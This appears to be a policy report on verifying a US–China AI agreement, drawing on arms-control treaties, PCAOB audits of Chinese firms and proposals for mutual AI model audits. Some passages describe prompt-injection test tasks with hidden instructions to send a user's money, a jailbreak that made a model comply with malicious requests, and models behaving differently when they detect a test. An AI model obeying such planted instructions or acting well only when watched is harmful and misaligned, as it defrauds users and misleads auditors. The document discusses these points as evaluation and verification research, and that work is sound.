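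No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013 and Britain accused Russia of poisoning people in Salisbury with a nerve agent in 2018. A government that demands an inspection has to make a public accusation and perhaps reveal how it got its information, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused looks innocent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that challenge inspections go unused when a great power backs the suspect. Under a US–China agreement, the suspect would itself be a great power. The INF and New START treaties avoided this problem by giving each side a yearly quota of short-notice inspections, which it could use without accusing the other.

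### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no verification system. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. Russia admitted this in 1992.

Negotiators began work on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the proposed visits would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefense work and companies' trade secrets. The negotiations collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors. Both objections can be true, because a small laboratory can make a weapon in a few weeks and clean up. Inspectors would need to see a great deal to be confident that it hadn't, and most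 of what they saw would be legitimate secrets.

### When checking reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that this conflict, which they call the transparency–security trade-off, is the main reason arms control is so rare. Whatever lets an inspector confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also help the inspector's government attack the base.

In their model, one country might arm and another monitors it. The chance of detection has to reach a certain minimum, as in the deterrence condition above, but it also must not exceed a maximum. Beyond that maximum, the monitoring country has enough access to learn so much that it would do better to attack, or to race ahead, than to keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If deterrence takes a 67 percent chance of detection, but any access that gives more than a 50 percent chance is dangerous,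 no deal is possible, even though both countries would prefer one to an arms race.

In the model, if monitoring revealed nothing useful except whether each country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the two countries could keep adding access until detection was likely enough. This assumes that full access would always expose cheating, which is reasonable for missiles but less obviously so for computation.

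There is strong historical evidence that leaders feared what inspections would reveal. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam. This made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while limits on large warships succeeded because spies could count the ships. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. These cases illustrate the trade-off between proving compliance and exposing weaknesses, but the theory is harder to test, because that requires measuring how severe the trade-off was in each case without looking at whether a deal followed.

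Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worse when the restricted item is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, and when it is kept near other secrets. Inspecting sites that belong to civilian firms should be safer, so a commercial data center is a better candidate for inspection than a missile base, at least if no military customer rents its chips.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

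Countries can ease the trade-off by designing an instrument that measures the agreed quantity and little else, and by letting both sides test it. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for measuring nuclear explosions in 1988.

The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they had not ratified it. American officials suspected from earthquake sensor readings that Soviet tests exceeded the limit. But the rock under the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada could make a Soviet explosion look more than twice its real size. The Reagan administration preferred to have technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. Soviet officials preferred seismic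 measurement, which didn't require Americans at their test site.

The two governments tried both methods in 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in September. Each team could compare its cable readings with the seismic data and with the other team's results, and neither had to see the other's bomb. The governments finished new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December, 16 years after it was signed.

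The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed on the limit, so the experiment can't show that joint technical work will produce an agreement where none exists. Their leaders also wanted it to succeed, and had signed the INF Treaty less than a year earlier. But the experiment did replace an argument about cheating with one about measurement, which was easier to resolve.

### Who inspects, according to 33 treaties

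Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database at Uppsala University. The clearest pattern was that treaties with many members leave inspection to an institution far more often than treaties between two countries do, in 47.4 percent of cases compared with 4.9 percent. In the two-country treaties, the parties inspect each other in 95 percent of cases. Two governments can manage visits to each other, but a hundred would need thousands of separate arrangements. A neutral inspector's findings are also harder to dismiss as political.

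National technical means, such as a country's own satellites and sensors, appear almost entirely in two-party agreements. All ten clauses that forbid interference with the other side's systems are bilateral, and so are all seven bans on concealment. The clauses against interference made this kind of spying legitimate. International institutions use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of countries that inspect each other. Examples include the IAEA's cameras and seals and the 337 facilities of the network that detects nuclear tests.

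These figures show what negotiators wrote into treaties, not whether the mechanisms caught anyone cheating. The dataset also leaves out negotiations that failed because the parties could not agree on verification. Judging by these figures, mutual inspection is the normal choice for two rivals like the United States and China, and there are good precedents for a promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. The researchers favor a new international inspectorate because they have a treaty with many members in mind.

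### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Andersson Sundén and colleagues list three differences between AI and the weapons in these treaties. One is that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas sarin has no civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) describes the general dilemma of governments that want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Some chemicals also have both kinds of use, and OPCW inspectors have dealt with ones like thiodiglycol for decades. But a chemical's properties don't change, and a treaty can list it by name. Judging whether an AI model is dangerous requires testing what it can do, and the result may change with better prompting or new tools.

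The speed of AI development is a bigger problem. The chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, but AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. At Votkinsk, it took 22 months to get an X-ray machine running, long enough for a frontier AI model to probably become obsolete. Inspectors would need authority to revise their methods without renegotiating the agreement.

The third difference is pay. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company earns perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years, so it keeps losing experienced people. The pay gap matters most for an international body with civil-service salaries. The United States staffed its inspection site at Votkinsk largely through a contractor, the Hughes Technical Services Company. A government that badly wanted to check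 Chinese data centers could pay market rates for the few dozen experts it needed. Much of the work, such as counting chips and checking seals, does not require a top researcher.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks AI compares fairly well with nuclear technology in what inspectors could count, because frontier training needs huge, visible buildings and chips from very few suppliers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, while the dual-use goods on the nuclear export-control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Belfield concedes that the argument would weaken if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less compute. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, agree that inspectors could start counting chips immediately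 if governments let them in, but consider it much harder to establish what the chips are being used for.

Under the INF Treaty, any SS-20 missile leaving the Soviet plant at Votkinsk would have been a violation, and American inspectors could have identified it with an X-ray machine. AI chips are legal, like the uranium in a power station, so inspectors would have to detect their misuse. The IAEA can detect misuse of uranium because diverted material is missing from the stock and enrichment leaves particles on the walls. Neither method would detect a forbidden training run, which removes no chips from the rack and leaves no trace on them.

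## What the United States and China have already let each other inspect

American inspectors have been reading confidential records from Chinese accounting firms since 2022, after China had refused for more than a decade. These inspections are the closest precedent for a mutual audit of AI companies, where any evidence of a forbidden training run would be mostly in company records.

### How American inspectors got into Chinese audit files

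A company that sells shares in the United States must hire an auditor registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board's inspectors review the auditor's work papers, which contain the bank confirmations, contracts and calculations behind the audit. They judge whether the auditor had enough evidence to sign the audit report, but don't repeat the audit. They do this in more than 50 jurisdictions.

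China kept out inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator. Chinese officials argued that audit work papers could contain state secrets, and The Accountant attributed part of the problem to Chinese law. A 2013 agreement let the board request documents for investigations but gave it no right to inspect. Meanwhile, Chinese companies kept raising money in New York. According to the PCAOB, 15 audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong signed audit reports for 191 public companies in the 13 months to September 2021. Those companies were worth about $1.9 trillion together.

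After Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted in 2020 that employees had invented about $300 million of sales, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. The act requires the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign government is blocking its inspections. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, companies must first disclose in their annual reports that they use the affected auditors. As passed, the act required the SEC to ban trading in their shares after three years of findings that inspections were blocked. The PCAOB made its first finding against China in December 2021, so a ban could have begun in 2024.

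The Chinese authorities signed an agreement with the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) on 26 August 2022. Two weeks earlier, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure would exclude some of the most sensitive files from later inspections. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement lists three conditions: the board alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, its inspectors would see complete work papers and could keep what they needed, and they could question anyone who had worked on an audit. Inspectors could view a few kinds of information, such as personal data, but not take copies.

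The two governments described this deal differently, as they later did with AI, though both descriptions of the deal were accurate. The Americans emphasized that they would choose their targets without consulting anyone in China. China's securities regulator emphasized that documents would pass through Chinese officials, who would also take part in interviews.

More than 30 PCAOB staff then worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks, inspecting eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) explains how they tested the agreement. They chose types of audits that China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned companies. They asked for documents in two batches, one halfway through and one at the end, and the Chinese authorities met both deadlines. When one firm disclosed something new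 on the first day, the inspectors added another audit to their list. On 15 December the board withdrew its finding against China. Later that month, Congress changed the law so that any new obstruction would lead to a trading ban after two years instead of three.

In inspection reports published in May 2023, the board said it had found serious deficiencies in all four audits it examined at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC. Such a deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, but the accounts may still be correct. Across all the firms it inspected that year, the board expected to find such problems in about 40 percent of audits. The findings are fairly good evidence that the inspectors saw real files, because files prepared for show would have looked better. They don't show that Chinese auditing is twice as bad as auditing elsewhere, because they cover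 only eight audits, selected partly for risk. The board had also said that its preliminary findings resembled those of first inspections in other countries.

The current quality of the access is less clear. In February 2026 SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that the board's new members would examine whether there was "robust access by competent auditors", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) describes suspicions that China may be gaming the agreement. In October the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior regulators in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports the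 American position that inspections in China would meet the same standards as before and that cooperation depended on continued full access.

### Why China agreed

The threat worked partly because it had a timetable and didn't depend on a government deciding to make an accusation, as a challenge inspection of a chemical plant does. The 2020 law required the PCAOB to determine whether it had access and the SEC to act on the finding. The penalty would have hurt American shareholders too, but Chinese companies stood to lose their access to the world's largest stock market.

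It also helped that the inspectors asked only whether an auditor had enough evidence, not what a state-owned oil company was planning. Auditing standards specify what a file should contain, so an experienced inspector can often tell when something is missing. No comparable standard exists for the records of a training run, so an AI company could leave out an embarrassing log without creating an obvious gap.

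Hong Kong was a useful place to start, though as Chinese territory it was hardly neutral. The Americans could work there without going to the mainland, and Chinese officials could control how the files got there. By October 2026 inspectors were working in Shanghai, which suggests that location mattered most at the beginning, when neither side knew how the other would behave. The rule that inspectors could look at files but not copy them served the same purpose as the covers that Russian hosts put over warheads while Americans counted them.

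The comparison with AI has two serious weaknesses. China's government had little reason to protect a careless auditor, and had itself punished Luckin. It would have much more reason to help hide an AI program it considered vital to national security. The audit process was also slow, with the first reports coming nearly nine months after the agreement was signed. That delay is acceptable for a company's accounts but could be too long for a frontier model.

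In practice, only the American side carried out inspections under the agreement, because very few American companies list their shares in mainland China. China's securities regulator called the agreement reciprocal because its terms let either side inspect audit firms in the other's territory.

### Other inspections in China

American officials also visit Chinese companies to check that sensitive goods are with the buyer named on the export licence and are being used for the stated purpose. A 2004 understanding allows these *end-use checks*, which China's commerce ministry arranges and attends. For years the ministry often delayed them. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced that if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, the department would start putting the buyer on a list of unverified companies. After another 60 days, it would start moving the buyer to a list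 with much harsher export restrictions. China began allowing more checks, and within a year the department had taken dozens of Chinese companies off the unverified list. These checks also run only one way, and access again improved only after the United States set a deadline backed by a penalty.

A visit shows where a chip is only on that day, since the owner can move it afterward. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) surveys ways to keep checking a chip's location, including one that times how quickly the chip answers a trusted server. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometers from the server, because the signal has to travel both ways. This would reveal that a chip had moved from Singapore to Beijing, but not what it was computing. The survey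 argues that using such methods for export controls would also test them for future AI agreements.

China has accepted international inspectors for decades. As a recognized nuclear-armed state, it chooses which civilian nuclear facilities to offer to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the agency inspects only a few of them. The United States has a similar arrangement. The inspections are loosely reciprocal, but they reveal almost nothing about either country's weapons. In China, the IAEA works alongside two national nuclear bodies that both sit within Party-led ministries. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, regards full regulatory independence as unrealistic in China but considers this combination of competence and outside oversight a useful precedent for AI.

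Chemical weapons inspections are a better example of equal treatment. China and the United States both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention and admit its inspectors to commercial plants under the same rules. Japan also pays to destroy chemical shells that its army left in China in 1945, and the inspectors watch the destruction.

Both countries also host stations in the international network that detects nuclear tests. China has 11 stations and a laboratory, and the United States has more than 30 stations. Chinese staff run the ones in China, and the data goes to an international center in Vienna that shares it with all members. The arrangement is reciprocal and requires no foreign inspectors. China signed the test-ban treaty in 1996, but the first station on its soil was not certified until 2016. Neither country has ratified the treaty, and it is not in force, so nobody can demand an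 on-site inspection under it.

According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the Chinese physicist Yang Fujia arranged for scientists and intelligence staff from the US weapons program to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapons sites, including the Lop Nur test site. The Americans learned about the geology and the depth of the test tunnels, which later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese nuclear weapons more precisely. In return, they offered expertise in tracking nuclear material and verifying arms control agreements. The visits were not part of a treaty or meant to verify a commitment, but they show that China has sometimes opened highly secret sites when it wanted something in return. They also illustrate the transparency–security trade-off, since the visitors took home military intelligence. The wider exchanges between the two countries' nuclear laboratories collapsed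 in 1999, after a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

### A proposal by researchers from both countries

On 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Safe AI Forum, which organizes talks between Chinese and Western AI scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). Its 12 authors, including Wang Dong of Peking University and Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, draw on past cooperation to ask what the two countries could verify about AI and where the limits are. They don't speak for their governments, but they had to find wording that researchers in both countries could sign.

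The paper agrees with Wagman that checking would let the two governments commit to more, and it examines how to turn a broad goal into concrete claims that someone can check. "Frontier models should be safe" is too vague to check. A company could instead claim that it ran an agreed test for biological weapons risks on a model before release, that the model passed, and that customers are using the same version.

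Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches to verifying claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. In the example, a verifier might want all three. For oversight, inspectors could read the test records and interview the people who ran the test, much as the PCAOB does with auditors. This could help them judge whether the test was any good, but interviews can't establish which model is running at a given time. For proof, the company could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights it tested, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. Matching it later would show that the company still had the same weights without revealing them, though it wouldn't show whether the test was any good. Equipment in the data center could then help confirm that the chips serving customers were running those weights.

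According to the paper, these mechanisms may take time to become workable. Some are much less mature than others, and finding arrangements that both countries would accept will take more research, testing, and discussions with public authorities and industry. The approach the paper favors includes dialogue and research and development on verification that both sides can trust, so that the two countries are better prepared if more capable systems call for more ambitious measures.

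*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) supports the emphasis on research. It considers whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm, and finds that verification mechanisms may be a suitable area for cooperation. The two papers share some authors, so the endorsement isn't entirely independent. But the two governments also have a practical reason to do the work together, because neither would rely on a measuring device that the other had built alone. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 dealt with the same problem.

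The audit case suggests that research and dialogue won't be enough. The PCAOB already had an inspection method that it used around the world, yet China refused to let it in for more than a decade. Access came only after Congress set a deadline and a penalty for refusing. Joint research on AI verification could likewise produce good instruments that neither government ever allows into a real data center. The research is still needed, though, because a threat can't force a company to submit to a test that doesn't yet exist.

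A one-sided threat like the 2020 law would also poorly suit a mutual audit, in which both countries have to open their companies. The penalty could instead be reciprocal: if one government blocked an agreed visit for 60 days, for example, the other could close its own sites until the visit went ahead. That would give each side a reason to allow visits, if it valued what its inspectors were learning more than what it could hide by refusing.

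## Mutual audits of AI models and companies

In a *mutual audit*, the United States and China would each get structured evidence about the other's AI models and the companies that make them, judged against a standard both accept. Testing a model shows what it can do, while auditing a company shows whether its controls work, for example whether anyone acts when a test finds a problem.

How much an auditor learns depends on access. An auditor using the public interface can only ask questions and read the answers, which shows how the product behaves with its safeguards on. Access to internal versions, including unreleased models and ones without safeguards, shows what the developer has built. An auditor with a copy of the weights can run the model on separate computers, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and hide the test questions from the developer, but a company that hands over its weights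 has given away its product. Training records can show how much compute went into a model and whether it was developed from a model the company didn't disclose.

### Who does the auditing

In *cross-testing*, each country's experts test the other's models. This already happens without anyone's permission, because many leading Chinese developers publish their weights. In September 2025 the US government's testing body published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The commerce secretary cited the results as evidence that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Xiao describes a similar episode in China, where the national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor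 in Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba banned the model internally. Both findings may be useful, but using test results to make accusations doesn't encourage companies to offer more access.

Access is also unequal. American testers can download the weights of Chinese models, while the leading American models are closed, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't officially offer theirs in China. Equal cross-testing would require American companies to let Chinese government experts test internal versions, which is hard to imagine at present. Since the verifier runs the test, a pass would be good evidence about the copy tested, but it would provide no evidence about models the developer withheld.

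Under *mutual recognition*, each country's auditors examine domestic companies against a shared standard, and the governments exchange results. The auditors could see everything, including weights and training records, because none of it would leave the country. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a related argument that national institutes may be able to run tests requiring deep access and security clearance only on models from their own jurisdiction. But a pass shows only that the other country's auditor vouches for the model. Governments could partly make up for this by inspecting each other's auditors, as American accounting inspectors do in China.

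Aviation regulators in the United States and China can rely on each other's work without having to accept judgments they doubt. Under a 2017 agreement, they avoid duplicate work by accepting much of what the other has done to certify an aircraft. But in March 2019 China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the United States did, and it waited about a year longer to let the plane fly again.

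The remaining option is a third party that audits companies in both countries. It would need the same access in each, including model weights and training records for the most serious questions, and its approval would be more credible than a government's assurances about its own companies. But the Council on Foreign Relations, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warns that even a purely American body with early access to every leading lab's models would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. A body with access in both countries would be an even more tempting target. Belfield considers an international agency of US allies more likely than one that includes China, partly because of fears about Chinese espionage.

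Mutual recognition therefore looks like the most realistic place to start. It requires each country to have auditors and a standard worth recognizing.

### What the United States has in place

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the broadest American commitment to outside audits. President Trump and six companies signed the voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for internal controls that monitor what models can do, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. It also calls for an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them independently, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the results.

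*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House added a timetable on 3 December. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have until 31 December to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for completing any of their work.

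The accord also does not define who counts as an auditor or what makes one independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a company could agree on a narrow scope, or hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was judging. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. A Chinese regulator reading a favorable report could not tell whether the audit had been rigorous or lenient.

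The US government does some testing itself. Its civilian body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House.

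The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) is the main authority for cyber capabilities. An executive order of June 2026 sets up classified tests to determine which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before sharing such a model with other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process as a licensing requirement. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, and proposes federally funded research centers as outside assessors.

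The administration finalized the voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but China can't recognize the framework as a standard without being allowed to read it.

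### What China has in place

China's system is compulsory, and more of it is public. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file with regulators before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a category that covers most chatbots. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, sets numerical pass marks. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When human reviewers check the model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 of them, at least 90 percent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer.

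Chinese companies are used to testing their models against a numerical pass mark. However, these tests mostly concern content, such as political material, discrimination and private information, so an American official would learn little from a pass about whether a model could help someone make a weapon. China's filing rules also apply only to services for the public, so a company that builds a powerful model and uses it only internally doesn't have to file it.

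The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, represents China in exchanges with other countries' AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing organizations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its members have the expertise to run serious tests on companies' models, but government agencies, not CnAISDA, have the power to require them. An agreement would have to name both the laboratory that does the testing and the agency that can make a company cooperate.

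The US and China have some common ground to build on. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. They collected the documents in April 2024, so the comparison relies heavily on an order by President Biden that Trump later revoked. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) called for joint discussions of AI evaluation and safety testing.

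### Joint tests by AI safety institutes

Some governments have already tested models together through an international network of ten AI safety institutes and government offices, which has published three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in 2024, and a larger group then tested chatbots in several languages. China is not a member and took part in none of them. The United States did not take part in the third, in July 2025.

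That exercise tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools to carry out tasks. According to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the half on cybersecurity. In Singapore's half, two models were each tested on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as retrieving another person's chat history. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. To pass, the agent had to refuse the harmful request or ignore the hidden instruction.

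The larger model passed about 46 percent of the time on average, and the smaller one about 23 percent, though the exercise was meant to improve methods rather than rank models. Two other AI models graded the agents' behavior, and people then checked the grades. One AI judge disagreed with the human graders in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 percent. The AI judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans. If the United States and China relied on an AI judge, a model's score could therefore depend on the language of the test. The samples were small, so a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks, and each model took the test only once in each language.

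*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in all three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. Kenya contributed ten new fraud tasks to the third, but the published reports don't show it running a model in any of the exercises. Canada was in much the same position. Neither the United States nor China would accept that role in an audit that affected its security. Each would want to run the tests itself and be able to repeat them.

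### A worked example: biological weapons

The two countries could agree to test whether new models would help someone make a biological weapon. Xiao considers misuse by terrorists and criminals the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, and neither government wants them to have this help. But a good set of test questions is itself dangerous, because it shows where an amateur would get stuck. It might also reveal what a country's biodefense scientists know.

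The two governments could avoid this problem by sharing the test method but keeping their questions secret. They would first publish a protocol that sets out the broad topics, the number of questions, the tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets, and how human experts score the answers. The protocol would require tests with the safeguards both on and off, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Experts in each country would then write their own questions and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, so that nobody could later swap in an easier set unnoticed.

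Two secret sets will differ in difficulty, so a pass mark of, say, 25 percent would mean different things in the two countries. To correct for this, both could run their questions on the same reference models, which anyone can download. They would choose one that both consider acceptably safe and make its score the limit. With 400 questions in each set, the results might look like this:

| Model tested | Score on US questions | Score on Chinese questions |
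|---|---|---|
| Weak reference model | 12% | 7% |
| Reference model that sets the limit | 30% | 18% |
| Strong reference model | 55% | 38% |
| New American model | 24% | not tested |
| New Chinese model | not tested | 21% |

A higher score means more dangerous knowledge. The Chinese model's lower score makes it seem safer than the American model, but it took a harder test. It scored above its limit of 18 percent, while the American model scored below its limit of 30 percent.

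The protocol also has to allow for chance. A score of p on n questions has a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For the American model, that is 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76/400), or about 4 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 20 to 28 percent. If the whole range must lie below the limit, the American model passes. With the same score on only 100 questions, the margin would be about 8 points and the model would fail.

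Each government would then send the other the name of the model, a fingerprint of its weights, the score and the margin. Neither would share the dangerous questions or the weights themselves. The two laboratories could also check that they follow the protocol in the same way by testing the same reference model on a shared set of harmless biology questions. If one measured a score of 60 percent and the other 75 percent, they would look for the mistake before trusting each other's secret results.

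A pass would show that the new model gave no more help on these questions than a model already available to everyone. It wouldn't cover dangers that the questions missed, or a model that a military laboratory had never declared. The result would also depend on the testers' honesty. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists, among subjects for future research, how to check that countries really carry out the evaluations they have agreed to. If a Chinese company later published the model's weights, American experts could run their own secret questions on it and expose a false pass. Chinese experts couldn't do this with a closed American model, because they would have to ask their questions through the public interface, where the company would see them.

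### When a pass stops being reliable

A company could submit a cautious version of a model for the audit and use a different one afterward. Auditors could rerun the tests on the version customers use and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart consider this less useful between states because the most capable models may never have a public interface. They are also unsure how well it would work against a developer trying to cheat. Comparing fingerprints of the weights is a better check, but it requires the data-center equipment that Shih and colleagues describe.

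A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so good behavior in an audit is only partial evidence of good behavior in use.

Even an honest audit result soon goes out of date. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that a one-time certificate doesn't work for systems that keep changing, and that models eventually score so well on a fixed test that it no longer distinguishes between them. Developers may also train on leaked questions, which is one reason to test models on data they haven't seen. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a platform that is meant to do this.

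The usual remedy is to test again, and some commercial auditors are starting to do this. Desai mentions a new American certification for AI agents that includes technical tests every three months. An agreement between governments could also require a new audit whenever a company retrains a model, gives it powerful new tools or makes its weights public. The audit for a public release of weights has to come before the release, because nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded.

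## Why model weights and training runs are hard to verify

Inspectors would find it hard to keep track of even unpublished weights. They can count missiles, mark them and watch them being destroyed, but a model's weights are a file that can be copied. Training a model takes a lot of physical equipment, so most proposals for verified limits focus on training. However, developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less computation, or with computation that does not look like training.

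### Weights as an object of control

A model's weights fit on one drive, but the file's size depends on how many bits store each weight. A trillion weights take up two terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured the files of Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 959 gigabytes, or about one byte per weight. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, which anyone can also download, has 2.8 trillion weights. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, gives its size as about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits.

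Extra copies of a model's weights exist even if nobody steals them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that developers normally train a model on many groups of chips at once, each with its own copy of the weights, and save many intermediate versions. Tamper-proof logs would not fully solve the problem of tracking copies, because someone might still extract the weights by measuring physical side effects of the computation, which the developer could do more easily than an outsider.

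If an agreement required a company to delete a dangerous model, inspectors could watch it wipe a drive, but they would not learn whether other copies existed. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, and cryptography helps with only part of it. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a way to prove, without revealing the weights, that someone has altered a model to remove part of what it learned, but the proof does not show that they erased the old version. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a country can prove it has a capability by using it, but proving that it lacks one takes a great deal of evidence. Under the earlier suggestion to destroy the weights of GPT-6, Mythos and Fable 5.1, inspectors would therefore have to rely largely on the companies' word that no copies remained.

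A secret copy would also be fairly easy to use. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The 4-bit version of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fit in the memory of 16 Nvidia GH200 chips, which together hold about 2.3 terabytes. The strictest treaty proposal sets its registration threshold at the computing power of 16 H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, counts a cluster of 16 GH200s as slightly below that threshold.

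A company could avoid giving its weights away by letting the verifier test them inside secure hardware that releases only a limited result, such as "pass" or "fail". Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, but they expect current versions of the technology to be hackable. Those versions may be secure enough for a company to cooperate with a friendly government, but not for an inspection by a rival with a strong intelligence service.

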